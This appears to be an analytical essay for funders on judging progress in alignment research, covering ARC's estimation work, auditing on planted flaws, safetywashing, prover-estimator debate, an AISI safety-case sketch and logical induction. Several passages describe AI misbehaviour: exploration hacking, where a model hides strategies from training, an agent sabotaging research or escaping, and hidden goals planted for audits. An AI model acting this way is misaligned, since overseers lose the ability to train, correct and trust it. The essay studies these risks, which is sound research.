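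ARC proved that, for a fixed depth and a sufficiently small error, sampling needs more computation than ARC's best algorithm, by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof doesn't specify how wide a network must be before the algorithm beats sampling, so ARC also ran experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. Its best algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations.

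The results for rare events matter more for ARC's final goal. Using about as much computation as drawing N samples, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N to within 30%. A set of N samples would have a 99% chance of including no such event.

ARC measured the margins in arithmetic operations, but its algorithms often took longer to run than sampling because ARC hadn't seriously tried to optimise them for the hardware. The algorithms also perform worse as networks get deeper. ARC also used its estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which worked, but no better than ordinary training.

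ARC described the general algorithm, cumulant propagation, in 2022. According to ARC, several details essential for a low error are new, and it found them only because it reorganised its research around beating sampling. This claim is hard to test, because nobody can rerun the four years of research without the target. ARC also has an interest in thinking that it chose well, and its staff and tools changed over the same period. But the claim is plausible. In 2022 a rough estimate could look fine, because nobody had said how accurate it needed to be. Once researchers compared it with sampling at the same amount of compute, they could see where it fell short. The claim could be true even if the approach never works on a real model.

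The result is strong evidence that ARC is making progress on the problems it set itself. The target was public before ARC published these results, ARC did not invent the baseline, and anyone can check the numbers with the published code. The result is much weaker evidence that the agenda is relevant, because nobody considers a network with random weights dangerous.

### What is missing for trained networks

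ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would update the estimate after each step of training, and ARC expects this to be much harder. In a wide random network, the values in each layer are close to normally distributed, so tracking the simplest deviations from a normal distribution is enough. Training can make particular complicated interactions important, and the current algorithm can't identify which ones to track.

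ARC has made some progress on one intermediate case, a network with a single, very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights has been trained. As of 2025, ARC had found a way to supply the explanation but was still working on an efficient way to compute the estimate from it. ARC called the setting fairly narrow.

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) shows how far researchers are from understanding networks completely. It is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, which ARC trained on simple algorithmic tasks and published as test cases for this kind of understanding. The largest that ARC thought it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. Gao hopes to make some version of GPT-1, which has about 117 million parameters, fully interpretable.

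ARC also has an unusual test of whether somebody has understood one of these networks. It treats an explanation as a mechanistic estimate of how well the network does its task, so a persuasive story is not enough, and two groups with different explanations can compare the accuracy of their estimates. This test would have been useful in the argument over sparse autoencoders.

Winer's overview divides ARC's plan into five ingredients, one of them optional. The state of each in 2026 was roughly as follows.

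| Ingredient | Progress by Winer's account |
|---|---|
| Estimators that don't rely on samples of the model's behaviour | An algorithm for random MLPs, and a method that ARC can extend to other architectures one by one |
| Finding structure as training adds it, and using it to improve the estimate | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
| Handling real inputs, such as what people ask a chatbot | Very little work so far, but ARC now sees a series of specific technical questions |
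| A mathematical definition of the behaviour to reward | Very little recent work, and in Winer's view the most neglected part |
| Detecting outputs that look good for the wrong reasons (optional) | On the back burner, and nobody has stated the problem precisely |

Winer wrote of the second ingredient that good examples on simple models would be a huge win and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". Funders should welcome this kind of statement, but it sets no deadline, so ARC could go ten years without good examples and still not clearly have failed. It would become a milestone if ARC added, for example, that it expects by the end of 2028 to beat sampling on a trained network with a few hundred parameters.

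David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, had already written a sequence of posts about ARC's long-term vision and several obstacles to it, which ARC announced on its site. Winer noted that the sequence predates most of the recent progress and leaves out much of what ARC now considers central, so outsiders should probably discount Matolcsi's criticism somewhat. But that doesn't mean the criticism has been answered, and the gaps in Winer's own list are large. The new target has mostly helped with the first ingredient.

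### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine learning competitions, opened a contest to improve on ARC's algorithms. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random MLP and estimates the average value of each neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd scores the estimates against very precise reference values from running each network on many samples. Every program has the same budget of arithmetic operations, so a faster computer doesn't help.

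ARC was pleased that its research could now advance by "hill-climbing on well-defined metrics". AI models are quickly getting better at such work, so ARC let contestants use them to see whether the models could do some of its research. It also allowed any method, including sampling, because it thought people should ultimately use whatever works best. ARC strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely.

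This made the contest a fairly good test of whether aiming for the number alone would lead people towards the insight. In the first phase, it mostly didn't. The networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons, and according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. When AIcrowd announced the second phase, it was still re-evaluating the first-phase entries and had not decided the results.

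The public write-ups give some idea of what happened. The participant jamesrahenry (2026) surveyed them with help from AI tools in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*. Many contestants improved on plain sampling, for example by running the network on carefully spaced directions instead of random ones, or by skipping neurons that were almost certain to be zero. In one team's measurements, the best spacing cut the squared error to about a third of what random inputs gave.

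Methods like ARC's struggled with depth because small errors in one layer's summary carry over into the next. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, doubling the depth from 4 to 8, 16 and then 32 layers multiplied the error of ARC's third-order method by 3.1, then 7.9, then 11.8. The fourth-order version ran out of memory at 32 layers. One team cut the third-order method's error at that depth by 77% by compressing the higher-order information much better, but the remaining error was still almost eight times that of the carefully spaced inputs.

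The same team got better results by combining the two approaches. It used a mechanistic calculation for the first nine layers to correct a sampling estimate of the last layer, which reduced the error by 17.6% and improved the result on 34 of 50 networks. Understanding the network's structure therefore helped, although the entry still depended mainly on sampling.

These write-ups may not be representative, since most of the higher-scoring contestants published nothing. AIcrowd also removed two entries at the top of the public leaderboard that were more accurate than any published technique could explain. jamesrahenry wrote that they were removed rather than explained, and nobody has said publicly how they worked. ARC had warned at the outset that the tool for counting operations could be hacked.

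For the second phase, the organisers changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, saying openly that they wanted to make methods like ARC's more competitive. The change makes sense if the purpose is to get outsiders to improve those methods, since they work best on wide, shallow networks and contestants would otherwise ignore them. But it weakens the second phase as a test of ARC's prediction, because if mechanistic methods win, they will have won where ARC already had reason to expect it. A funder should still count the first phase as a disappointment, but only a mild one, because ARC's prediction was about the best possible algorithms, and a few weeks of competition may not have found them.

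ARC also has a prize that doesn't depend only on the score. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) offer $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for the method that most improves ARC's understanding of the problem. ARC said it was less interested in entries that rely heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or indecipherable code. This prize rewards the understanding that the score was supposed to stand in for. But ARC evaluates the entries itself, so outsiders again have to trust its judgment.

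ARC's target depends heavily on the condition that the algorithm be mechanistic. Meeting the target under this condition probably does require the insight ARC wants, but without it, a clever sampling algorithm can improve its score on the benchmark. This is awkward because anyone with a computer can measure speed and accuracy, while ARC's own researchers can't fully define "mechanistic".

### Should alignment auditing become a field where numbers go up?

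Alignment auditors investigate whether a trained model has hidden goals or other dangerous tendencies. In 2025, Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed turning their work into what Carlsmith calls "number go up" research. Marks suggested having AI agents audit models in which researchers have planted a flaw. A new tool would count as progress if the agents found the flaws more often with it.

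Such tools are hard to judge without a shared score. When someone publishes a few striking discoveries made with a new method, readers have to guess whether a simpler method would have found the same things, as happened with sparse autoencoders. A shared score would make such comparisons routine. People who lack a feel for which results are important could also contribute, by trying many ideas and keeping the ones that score well. AI agents can repeat the same audit hundreds of times, which would be far too expensive with human auditors.

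The objection is that a bad metric is worse than none. Without a score, people at least know they can't tell which tools work, and they keep arguing about it. A bad score draws newcomers and funders towards whatever raises it, and developers may start to treat a high score as evidence that their models are safe. Suppose agents improve from finding 30% of planted flaws to 80%, but would still find only 10% of naturally occurring ones. A company that had been cautious about its audits might now release a model because an agent found nothing wrong with it.

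Researchers usually plant a flaw in a model by training it further on a narrow set of examples, which may leave traces in the network that a flaw from ordinary training wouldn't. A tool could easily score very well by detecting these traces and still be useless on a real model. Researchers who keep whatever raises the score will keep that tool, even if nobody intends to cheat.

Both sides can agree that a good metric would be valuable and that the available ones are imperfect. They disagree about whether tools that find more planted flaws will also find more of the flaws that arise on their own. If the two abilities are even loosely correlated, a whole field can use the score to make steady progress, and researchers can improve the planted flaws as they learn more. Otherwise, the score mostly measures how well people have learned to find a particular kind of planted flaw. Toy demonstrations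 depend on the same sort of transfer claim, but here a whole field would be working to exploit any gap.

ARC's score is less exposed to this problem in one respect, because it compares an estimate with a quantity anyone can measure by running the network enough times. A good score therefore at least means the estimate is right for that network. Auditors, by contrast, can check their answers only on the flaws they planted.

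They could partly test the disputed premise. Developers sometimes discover a real flaw in a model months after training it. If they keep the old version, agents that know nothing about the discovery could audit it with each available tool. If the tools that do best on planted flaws also do best on the real ones, researchers could trust Marks's number more. If the ranking changes, they would know to replace the number before spending years on it. The test would still be too optimistic, because it can include only flaws that somebody eventually found.

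## Progress that does not depend on AI capability

The audit score that Marks proposed could rise even if nobody improved the auditing tools, because the AI agents that run the audits get better with each new model. Alignment researchers often want signs of progress that don't depend on AI capability, but they use that phrase for three different things:

- A gain is separable if models' growing general ability doesn't explain it.
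- A result is lasting if it stays true however capable AI becomes.
- A result is early if people can reach it and check it before the dangerous system exists.

A result can have any one of these properties without the others. Suppose a developer trains a finished model to resist a known set of jailbreaks without changing its general ability. The gain is separable, but it isn't lasting, because a cleverer attacker may find a new jailbreak. It also isn't early, because the developer has to repeat the training and tests on every new model, including the first dangerous one.

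Suppose an AI system proves that a piece of security software is free of a certain kind of flaw. The proof is lasting progress, because no attacker can exploit a flaw that isn't there. But if only a dangerously capable system could have found the proof, that progress didn't come early, and it depended on AI becoming more capable.

A sandwiching experiment with this year's models gives early evidence about an oversight method. But a better AI assistant would improve next year's result even if the method stayed the same, and the method might fail with a model that tries to mislead its users.

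### Safety scores that rise with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything separable from general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, such as school mathematics and medical exam questions, and rescaled each benchmark's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then gave each model a capability score, which was a weighted sum of its 12 results, with the weights chosen so that the sum varied as much as possible between models (the first principal component). This score captured 70.8% of the variation in the results, so a single number could stand for most of what the 12 benchmarks measured. It was 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, for example, and −7.56 for a very small Qwen model.

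The team then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if the two orders are identical and around 0% if they are unrelated. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. The capability benchmarks' average correlation with one another was 67.5%.

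Some "alignment" benchmarks test whether a model gives the answers people prefer. MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions graded by AI, had a 78.7% correlation with capability, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, had a 62.1% correlation. The correlations with the computing used in training were almost the same, at 79.8% and 61.5%. A company could therefore train a larger model, get a better alignment score, and present it as a safety advance, which the paper calls safetywashing.

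These figures cover a small number of models, all from 2024 or earlier. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 62% across 26 models is compatible with a true value from about 30% to 80%, a range that includes the study's cut-off for "low". The cause of the correlation is also uncertain. Companies that can afford the most capable models can also afford the most safety training, so capability and safety training could rise together even if neither caused the other.

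A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as the paper acknowledges. A benchmark that scored models at random would also have a correlation near zero.

Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which safety benchmarks would be separable from capability, and recommended reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has since asked for something similar through its Alignment Project, which funds outside research. Its *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* calls for a benchmark of how well models judge research advice, with evidence that scores don't simply follow from more computing power or from training on tasks with checkable answers. It also calls for realistic problems on which larger models do no better than small ones, or do worse. AISI says it knows of no earlier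 work on either, so interest in separable measures seems to have grown faster than work to produce them.

The main objection to this approach is that greater capability may itself make models safer. Ren and colleagues agree that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. A model that understands instructions better will misread fewer of them, and a benchmark that records this measures a real improvement.

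I think the objection is right, but it matters less to a funder than to a company. A company deciding whether to release a model should count the improvement whatever caused it. A funder has to allow for the general improvement of AI, as ARIA asked its applicants to do. If a model trained with the programme's method scores 12 points higher than its predecessor, while comparable models trained without the method gained 10, the funder should credit the method with about two points. It would be better to test the same model with and without the method.

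Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate and was until recently AISI's chief scientist, doubts that safety will keep improving with capability past human level. If it did, someone could extend the objection and argue that nobody needs long-shot programmes. In an interview that Tom Reed recorded for 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, in June 2026, Irving described a DeepMind model called Sparrow. Its developers trained it to answer factual questions without saying racist things, and then to write poetry. It still avoided racism when it answered questions, but it readily wrote horrible racist poems.

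Reed replied that far more capable models would surely generalise better than that. Irving agreed that they may, but he thought people relied on this too much. He said that a current Claude model had mistaken his question about a rental contract for a cyberattack. That mistake is only weak evidence about catastrophes, since the model was too careful rather than too reckless. But a correlation among models below human level doesn't establish what happens above it.

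### Debate and the flaw nobody can find

Research on AI safety via debate aims for early results that last. Suppose an AI system writes a large change to a company's software, which would take a person days to review. In a debate, a second system claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first system defends the function by citing the documentation of a library it uses. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge then only has to check which version the company runs. Debates like this are recursive, meaning that at each step the debaters break a claim into smaller ones and argue about one of them.

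In 2018, Irving and his co-authors proved that a judge with limited time could reach the right answer to much harder problems than it could solve alone if both debaters played perfectly. When the debaters can also cross-examine each other, this extends to some problems whose full proofs would be exponentially long. But the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't cover future AI systems, even if they are far more capable than people.

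In 2020, Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, which she found by running debates between people at OpenAI. The debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who hadn't seen the problems. Barnes found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and fixed them one by one, until she reached one she couldn't fix. The dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument that was wrong somewhere, but neither debater knew where. The honest debater could only say that there must be a flaw, and the dishonest one would ask why nobody could point to it.

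For example, let x be the product of two very large primes. Both debaters can quickly check that x isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers below it into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false but would have to factor x to find out which.

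*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by changing the second debater's job. In each round, the prover, Alice, splits her claim into a few smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, says how likely each one is to be true, but doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low, and that claim becomes the subject of the next round. She earns points if Bob's new estimates contradict his earlier one in the direction she predicted. In the last round, the claims are small enough for a human to judge directly.

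Suppose Alice makes eight claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a one-in-eight chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 12.5 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, his estimate is off by about 1.6 points. She gains almost nothing because she can't show that his uncertainty was unreasonable.

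An honest Alice does better. If Bob lies about her main claim, he must either contradict himself in a later round or keep lying until the human judge catches him. The points increase each round, so her gain when he is caught exceeds her earlier losses combined.

The theorem shows that an honest Alice can guarantee herself a certain minimum average score, whatever Bob does. It also shows that if Alice is dishonest, some Bob can keep her average score close to what she earns from the questions she answers correctly, without using vastly more computing power than she does. Together, these results imply that when both debaters play nearly as well as they can, Alice's answers are almost always right.

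The guarantee for an honest Alice assumes that she knows the answers to all the smaller claims and that her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in those claims can't change the conclusion much. A review of medical studies can be stable. If two-thirds of the studies show that a drug works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. A 20-step proof is unstable because a single wrong step makes it fail, even though each step is 95% likely to be right if the error is equally likely to be in any of them.

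Unstable arguments don't make the method unsafe, since a good Bob can still win against false ones. But Alice will also lose with many true arguments, so the method may be useless for the questions those arguments answer.

### How far the theorem goes

The original 2018 debate theorem needed debaters with infinite computing power. The theorem in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares the computing power of the two debaters, Alice and Bob, so it can hold however capable they both become, provided Bob knows roughly what Alice knows. In the discussion of the paper, a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where a flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the two should be the same model or similar ones. He would not expect the result to hold if Alice were a much stronger model.

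"Not vastly more" computing power can still be a lot. The bound on Bob's size includes a factor of 2 to the power of 3q, where q is the number of claims Alice makes in each round. For eight claims, that is about 17 million. This is an upper limit, so a practical Bob may need much less. But the proof gives no usable way to find one, because its procedure for constructing Bob needs the true answers, which nobody would have.

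The theorem was an early result that people could check. The first version, from June 2025, defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem. Three other researchers found and fixed the error and became co-authors, and the corrected version is dated July 2026. A funder who treated the 2025 theorem as settled would have been wrong for about a year. But a persuasive philosophical argument with a similar mistake might have survived much longer, because the mistake would have been harder to demonstrate.

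It is less clear how much the theorem helps with the problem it was meant to solve. Barnes called the technical work impressive, but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. A judge could already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was doing this without also rejecting honest arguments, and she said the new method didn't solve the examples in her original post. Irving agreed with her at the time. A year later he told 80,000 Hours, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

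The inventor of debate and the person who found its main obstacle broadly agree on what the theorem achieved. The theorem is progress on the agenda because it shows exactly which honest arguments debate can protect. Its value for real systems depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody knows yet.

Experiments can't settle the matter yet either. According to Irving, current models manage only a couple of rounds of argument before their accuracy breaks down, whereas people can debate for hours. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained AI agents to play prover-estimator games and found that the agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that revealed nothing. The theorem describes how debaters behave once they play well, and this result is evidence that ordinary training may not get them there, though it doesn't show that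 every training method will fail.

### Splitting a distant goal into claims

A theorem about debate is only one part of an argument that a real system is safe. To find out what else such an argument would need, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at AISI sketched the whole argument, leaving the gaps in, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). They considered a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and is slightly more capable than people. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, sends out a research paper, and is then reset. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

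The argument that the agent is safe depends on four claims: it has learned to play the debate game well, the game rewards correct answers, the agent will stay about as honest once it is in use, and the few mistakes it still makes can't cause a disaster. Most of these claims have smaller parts. The table shows the most important parts and roughly where each stood by mid-2026.

| Key claim | What someone has to show | Kind of evidence | Position |
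|---|---|---|---|
| The agent plays well | Debaters with realistic computing power can play the game well | Mathematical | Partly proved, but with no practical way to find the estimator |
| | Training has stopped improving the agent's play | Empirical | Developers can measure this |
| | The agent has really reached its best play | Mathematical and empirical | Open, and a major gap |
| The game rewards correct answers | The game gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive debate | Mathematical | Proved on average, for stable arguments |
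| | An exhaustive debate would usually reach the truth | Mostly empirical | Open |
| The agent stays honest in use | Continued training corrects any drift | Empirical | Plausible if single mistakes do little harm |
| Remaining mistakes can't cause a disaster | Sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent can get away with | Expert analysis and calculation | Argued for one of three dangers |

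The major gap in the table comes from exploration hacking. During training, a model might deliberately avoid a strategy that would earn a high reward, such as a good counterargument, to keep it hidden from people. Training can't reinforce a strategy the model never tries, so the model could seem to have reached its best play when it hasn't. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for detecting this, but say nobody currently knows how to get a robust guarantee.

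The "exhaustive debate" in the table would include every possible argument and counterargument, with a human judge at the end of every branch. It is too large to run, so the real debate is a shortcut meant to reach the same answer. This helps only if the exhaustive debate would be right. In the discussion of the 2025 theorem, Irving pointed out that the exhaustive debate can itself be wrong if the judges share a bias. He was particularly worried about people's bias toward optimism about new safety schemes, because companies plan to use such methods to supervise AI systems that do safety research.

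UK AISI's Alignment Project has turned many of these gaps into research questions. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI asks for proofs that oversight methods like debate work, and for proofs that they can't. *Learning Theory* covers what training produces, since a model can do well on its training measure and still act unsafely elsewhere. For empirical work, UK AISI wants a set of debate questions on which a dishonest system could win with an obfuscated argument.

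This division of labour is useful in itself. In a 2025 talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau described how it lets people work on the parts at the same time and check each answer with a proof or an experiment. A complexity theorist can work on one row of the table without having a view on the rest of AI safety. Funders can also check the work, because each part comes with a description of the evidence that would support it.

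### Do the solved parts add up?

Solving parts of a problem brings the goal closer only if the list of parts is complete and the remaining parts can be solved. Suppose a safety case needs four independent claims. Three each have an 80% chance of being established, and the fourth, perhaps a guarantee against exploration hacking, has a 5% chance. The whole argument then has about a 2.6% chance of succeeding (0.8³ × 0.05). Establishing the three easier claims would complete three-quarters of the list but raise the chance of success only to 5%, while establishing only the hard claim would raise it to about 51%.

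Researchers also tend to do the easy parts of a project before the hard ones, so a funder who extrapolates from the rate at which the team is establishing claims will be too optimistic. Progress on the least likely claim is a better signal.

She should also multiply by the chance that the list is complete. If she thinks that is 50%, even the programme that has established the three easier claims has only a 2.5% chance of success. The AISI sketch divides possible disasters into sabotaged papers, malicious code and the agent's escape, then adds a separate claim that there are no others. The proposed evidence is an expert analysis of what could go wrong. This is reasonable, but it is conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, because no experiment can show that the experts have thought of everything.

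*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests another reason to doubt the list. Established safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas safety cases for AI alignment have mostly aimed to justify a system at the point of release. The AISI sketch is partly an exception because it includes continued training after release. But its top claim is about an agent already in use, so the argument would not cover a disaster during the agent's original training.

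Parts that are each sound may still fail to fit together. The sketch came out in May 2025 and relied on a debate method whose proof was still unpublished. The proof that appeared the next month was the one with the error. The overall argument survived because it needed only some proof of this kind, and the sketch allowed for other debate methods. But the proof applies to debaters who have reached their best play, and Guan and Hou's agents didn't reach it, so a gap remains between the proof and their results.

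Even a complete version would not achieve the final goal. The sketch assumes that a few mistakes do little harm, which by its own account probably won't be true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. The hope is that an agent made safe in this way could do some of the research that those systems will require. The sketch describes its argument as "not strong with current techniques".

The multiplication is too pessimistic in one respect, because a developer doesn't have to rely on a single argument. If the argument from debate has a 5% chance of working and an independent one based on interpretability has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one works is about 14.5%. Buhl and colleagues similarly argue that several independent arguments could add up to a decent safety case even if each has flaws. Research that provides something both arguments need, such as a way to detect exploration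 hacking, would be worth more than either calculation suggests.

Still, each argument in this style has the structure that prover-estimator debate handles worst: a chain of claims that can fail because one is false, even when every claim looks likely. A sensible Bob who read the AISI sketch would consider most of its claims fairly likely but its conclusion unlikely. He couldn't say which claim was false, and AISI couldn't show that he was being unreasonable.

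## Proved theorems as milestones in agent theory

A proved theorem is the only step in such a chain that can be settled conclusively. Once competent people have checked the proof, anyone who accepts the assumptions has to accept the conclusion, and advances in AI won't change that.

However, a proof only establishes that a conclusion follows from certain definitions. Suppose a theorist defines a safe agent as one that never takes an action on a forbidden list, and proves that agents of a certain design are safe. The proof can be correct even if the list omits an action that causes a disaster, or if nobody builds an agent of that design. The modelling gap is the difference between the objects a theorem is about and the AI systems people build, and rechecking the proof does not narrow it.

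Bridge engineers have the same kind of gap, but they can measure it by driving loaded lorries over the finished bridge. Agent theorists mostly can't measure theirs, because they often study agents that nobody could build. In *I am Nate Soares AMA*, a June 2015 question session on the Effective Altruism Forum, Soares said that MIRI wanted to know how to build a safe AI by brute force if it had absurd amounts of computing power. MIRI deliberately accepted a wide gap and hoped to narrow it later.

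Theorists get some feedback from mathematics. Soares's example was Stuart Armstrong's formal definition of an agent that is indifferent to whether people switch it off. Another researcher, Benja Fallenstein, found a way to blackmail such an agent, so the definition provably failed. But theorists can't prove in the same way that a definition is good, since that depends on what people wanted from it and what they go on to build.

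### Logical induction

A mathematician can have good reasons to believe a conjecture that nobody has proved. Ordinary probability theory can't describe this, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly consistent reasoner has to be as sure of it as she is of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, she has to give the claim a probability of zero. Either way, she can't be uncertain about the digit, even before she has calculated it.

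Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, treated a reasoner's beliefs as prices on a stock market. Every mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The share's price on a given day is the probability the reasoner assigns to the statement that day. A slow "deductive process" publishes theorems, for example by publishing on day n everything that has a proof of at most n characters.

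A trader is any strategy for buying and selling at the day's prices that a computer can work out in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, even though a proof comes out on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day never risks more than $5 and is $500 ahead after 1,000 days. This trader exploits the market, meaning that it has limited possible losses and unlimited possible gains.

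Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose someone proves that at least one of two statements is true, but neither has a proof of its own. A trader who bought ten shares of each, at 20 and 30 cents a share, has paid $5 for shares that must be worth at least $10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that the prices are therefore more than forecasts of whether someone will find a proof.

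A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it. This criterion weakens the standard in the Dutch book argument for probability theory, under which beliefs are irrational if a clever bookmaker could use them to extract unlimited money from the believer. No limited reasoner can meet that standard in mathematics, because a bookmaker only needs to know one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. A logical inductor only has to withstand strategies that someone could compute in a reasonable time.

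The main theorem is that, for any deductive process, a computer program can produce such a market. The program combines all the traders into one firm. It gives trader k, with a budget of b dollars, a weight of 2^−(k + b), which keeps the firm's total losses below $2. Every day it then looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, and these prices prevent that.

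Finding those prices is difficult because some statements are about the market itself, such as "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents". At a price below 50 cents the statement is true and traders should buy, and at 50 cents or more it is false and they should sell. The paper avoids the paradox by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do nothing at some price in between.

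### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists had wanted from a good reasoner about mathematics. They proved that logical inductors have 12 of them, some only approximately or in the long run. They designed for only two of the 12: a computer can calculate the probabilities, and no efficient trader can exploit them. The other 10 followed. Here are four of these results, each with its main limitation.

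| Property | What they proved | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Every price settles down, at $1 for provable statements and $0 for disprovable ones | Full consistency needs infinite time |
| Early recognition | If a program can quickly write out a list of provable statements, the price of the nth one on day n approaches $1, however long its proof | Nobody can say in general when this starts |
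| Calibration | Of the statements priced near 80 cents, about 80% turn out to be true | This holds in the long run, and only where the running share of true statements settles |
| Statistical patterns | If a list looks random, its prices approach the share of its statements that are true | The list has to look random to every efficient strategy that can see the prices |

The paper compares early recognition to G. H. Hardy's growing trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy could believe new ones long before anyone proved them.

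The digits of π illustrate the last row. Suppose the market must price, each day, the claim that a particular digit of π is a 7, and the digit is always too far out for anyone to compute in time. A good reasoner would say 10%. If the price keeps returning to 15 cents although about one claim in ten turns out to be true, a trader who sells at 15 cents pays out an average of 10 cents per share and gains 5. She can repeat this forever while limiting how much she has at stake. A logical inductor's prices can't be exploited in this way, so they must approach 10 cents. The argument assumes that no efficient strategy can pick out digits that are 7 more often than the rest, which is plausible but unproved.

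Ten properties followed from a criterion designed for two, which is good evidence that the team found something real. People with no stake in MIRI had asked for most of these properties decades earlier, so they could not have been chosen to fit this theorem. The team did choose which properties to list, but it included some that its algorithm lacks.

Some of the missing properties were unattainable. In 1964, Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner should become certain of a claim about all numbers as it sees more examples, but no computable method can do this and also become fully consistent in the limit. Such a theorem helps a research programme because researchers can stop looking for a method that does both.

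### What logical induction does not deliver

The paper calls the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and its running time abysmal. The algorithm also can't choose which problems to work on, so a user who cares about Goldbach's conjecture can't direct it to that problem.

They also proved that no program can calculate, for every provable statement, how long its price will take to get within a given distance of $1 and stay there. People could use such a program to decide whether any given statement has a proof, by searching for a proof while watching the price. If the price was still too low after one of the program's deadlines, they would know that no proof exists. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide this for every statement.

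Most of the guarantees are about the long run. A logical inductor would still be one if its prices were replaced with nonsense for any finite number of days, even the first trillion. An engineer therefore can't use the theorem to find out whether a particular AI system's confidence is reasonable today. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers made a similar complaint about an earlier MIRI paper.

The paper suggested narrowing the gap by picking a limited subject, using a collection of very fast traders, finding roughly stable prices with standard machine learning methods, and testing whether the resulting system learned logical patterns well. It left whether this would work as an open empirical question. This experiment would have made a good next milestone because it could have failed and its result would have been evidence about relevance.

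### Was the bar set in advance?

In October 2016, a month after the paper appeared, MIRI (2016) held another question session on the same forum. Soares recalled that a year earlier he had named five big open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. The problems were how to reason well under logical uncertainty, identify the best decision given a model of the world and a goal, learn about an environment from inside it, work out what goals refer to in a realistic model of the world, and reason about smarter reasoners. He said logical induction was serious progress on two of them, maybe three, and called this a good sign.

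The dates support Soares. On 11 June 2015, about fifteen months before the paper, someone asked him what advances MIRI hoped to achieve in five years. He thought a complete theory in that time was wildly optimistic, but said he would be thrilled by "concrete progress in any one of the topic areas" on MIRI's technical agenda, and gave logical uncertainty as one example. He had therefore committed himself to a subject and a time frame before the result existed, which many research groups never do.

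It still wasn't a milestone in the full sense, because he didn't say what would count as concrete progress, and he later judged his own organisation's success. "Two, maybe three" shows how much room that left. Another remark from 2015 would have made a better test. Soares said he would be thrilled by a working theoretical model of good reasoning for a reasoner smaller than its environment. Logical induction goes a long way towards this, since an inductor can have sensible beliefs about computations far too long for it to run. A sceptic could reply that a model that takes too long to run in practice doesn't count as a working one.

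An outsider would have found it hard to judge the work that led to the theorem. In April 2016, MIRI had published two papers on logical uncertainty. One gave a method for assigning probabilities that respect logical relationships between statements, and the other gave a method for learning from statistical patterns. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that neither was especially compelling by itself. MIRI was interested because the simple ways of achieving the two goals seemed incompatible. Garrabrant later found a way to achieve both. The precisely stated conflict was probably a better sign of progress than either partial solution, but the team had to explain it to anyone who read the papers separately.

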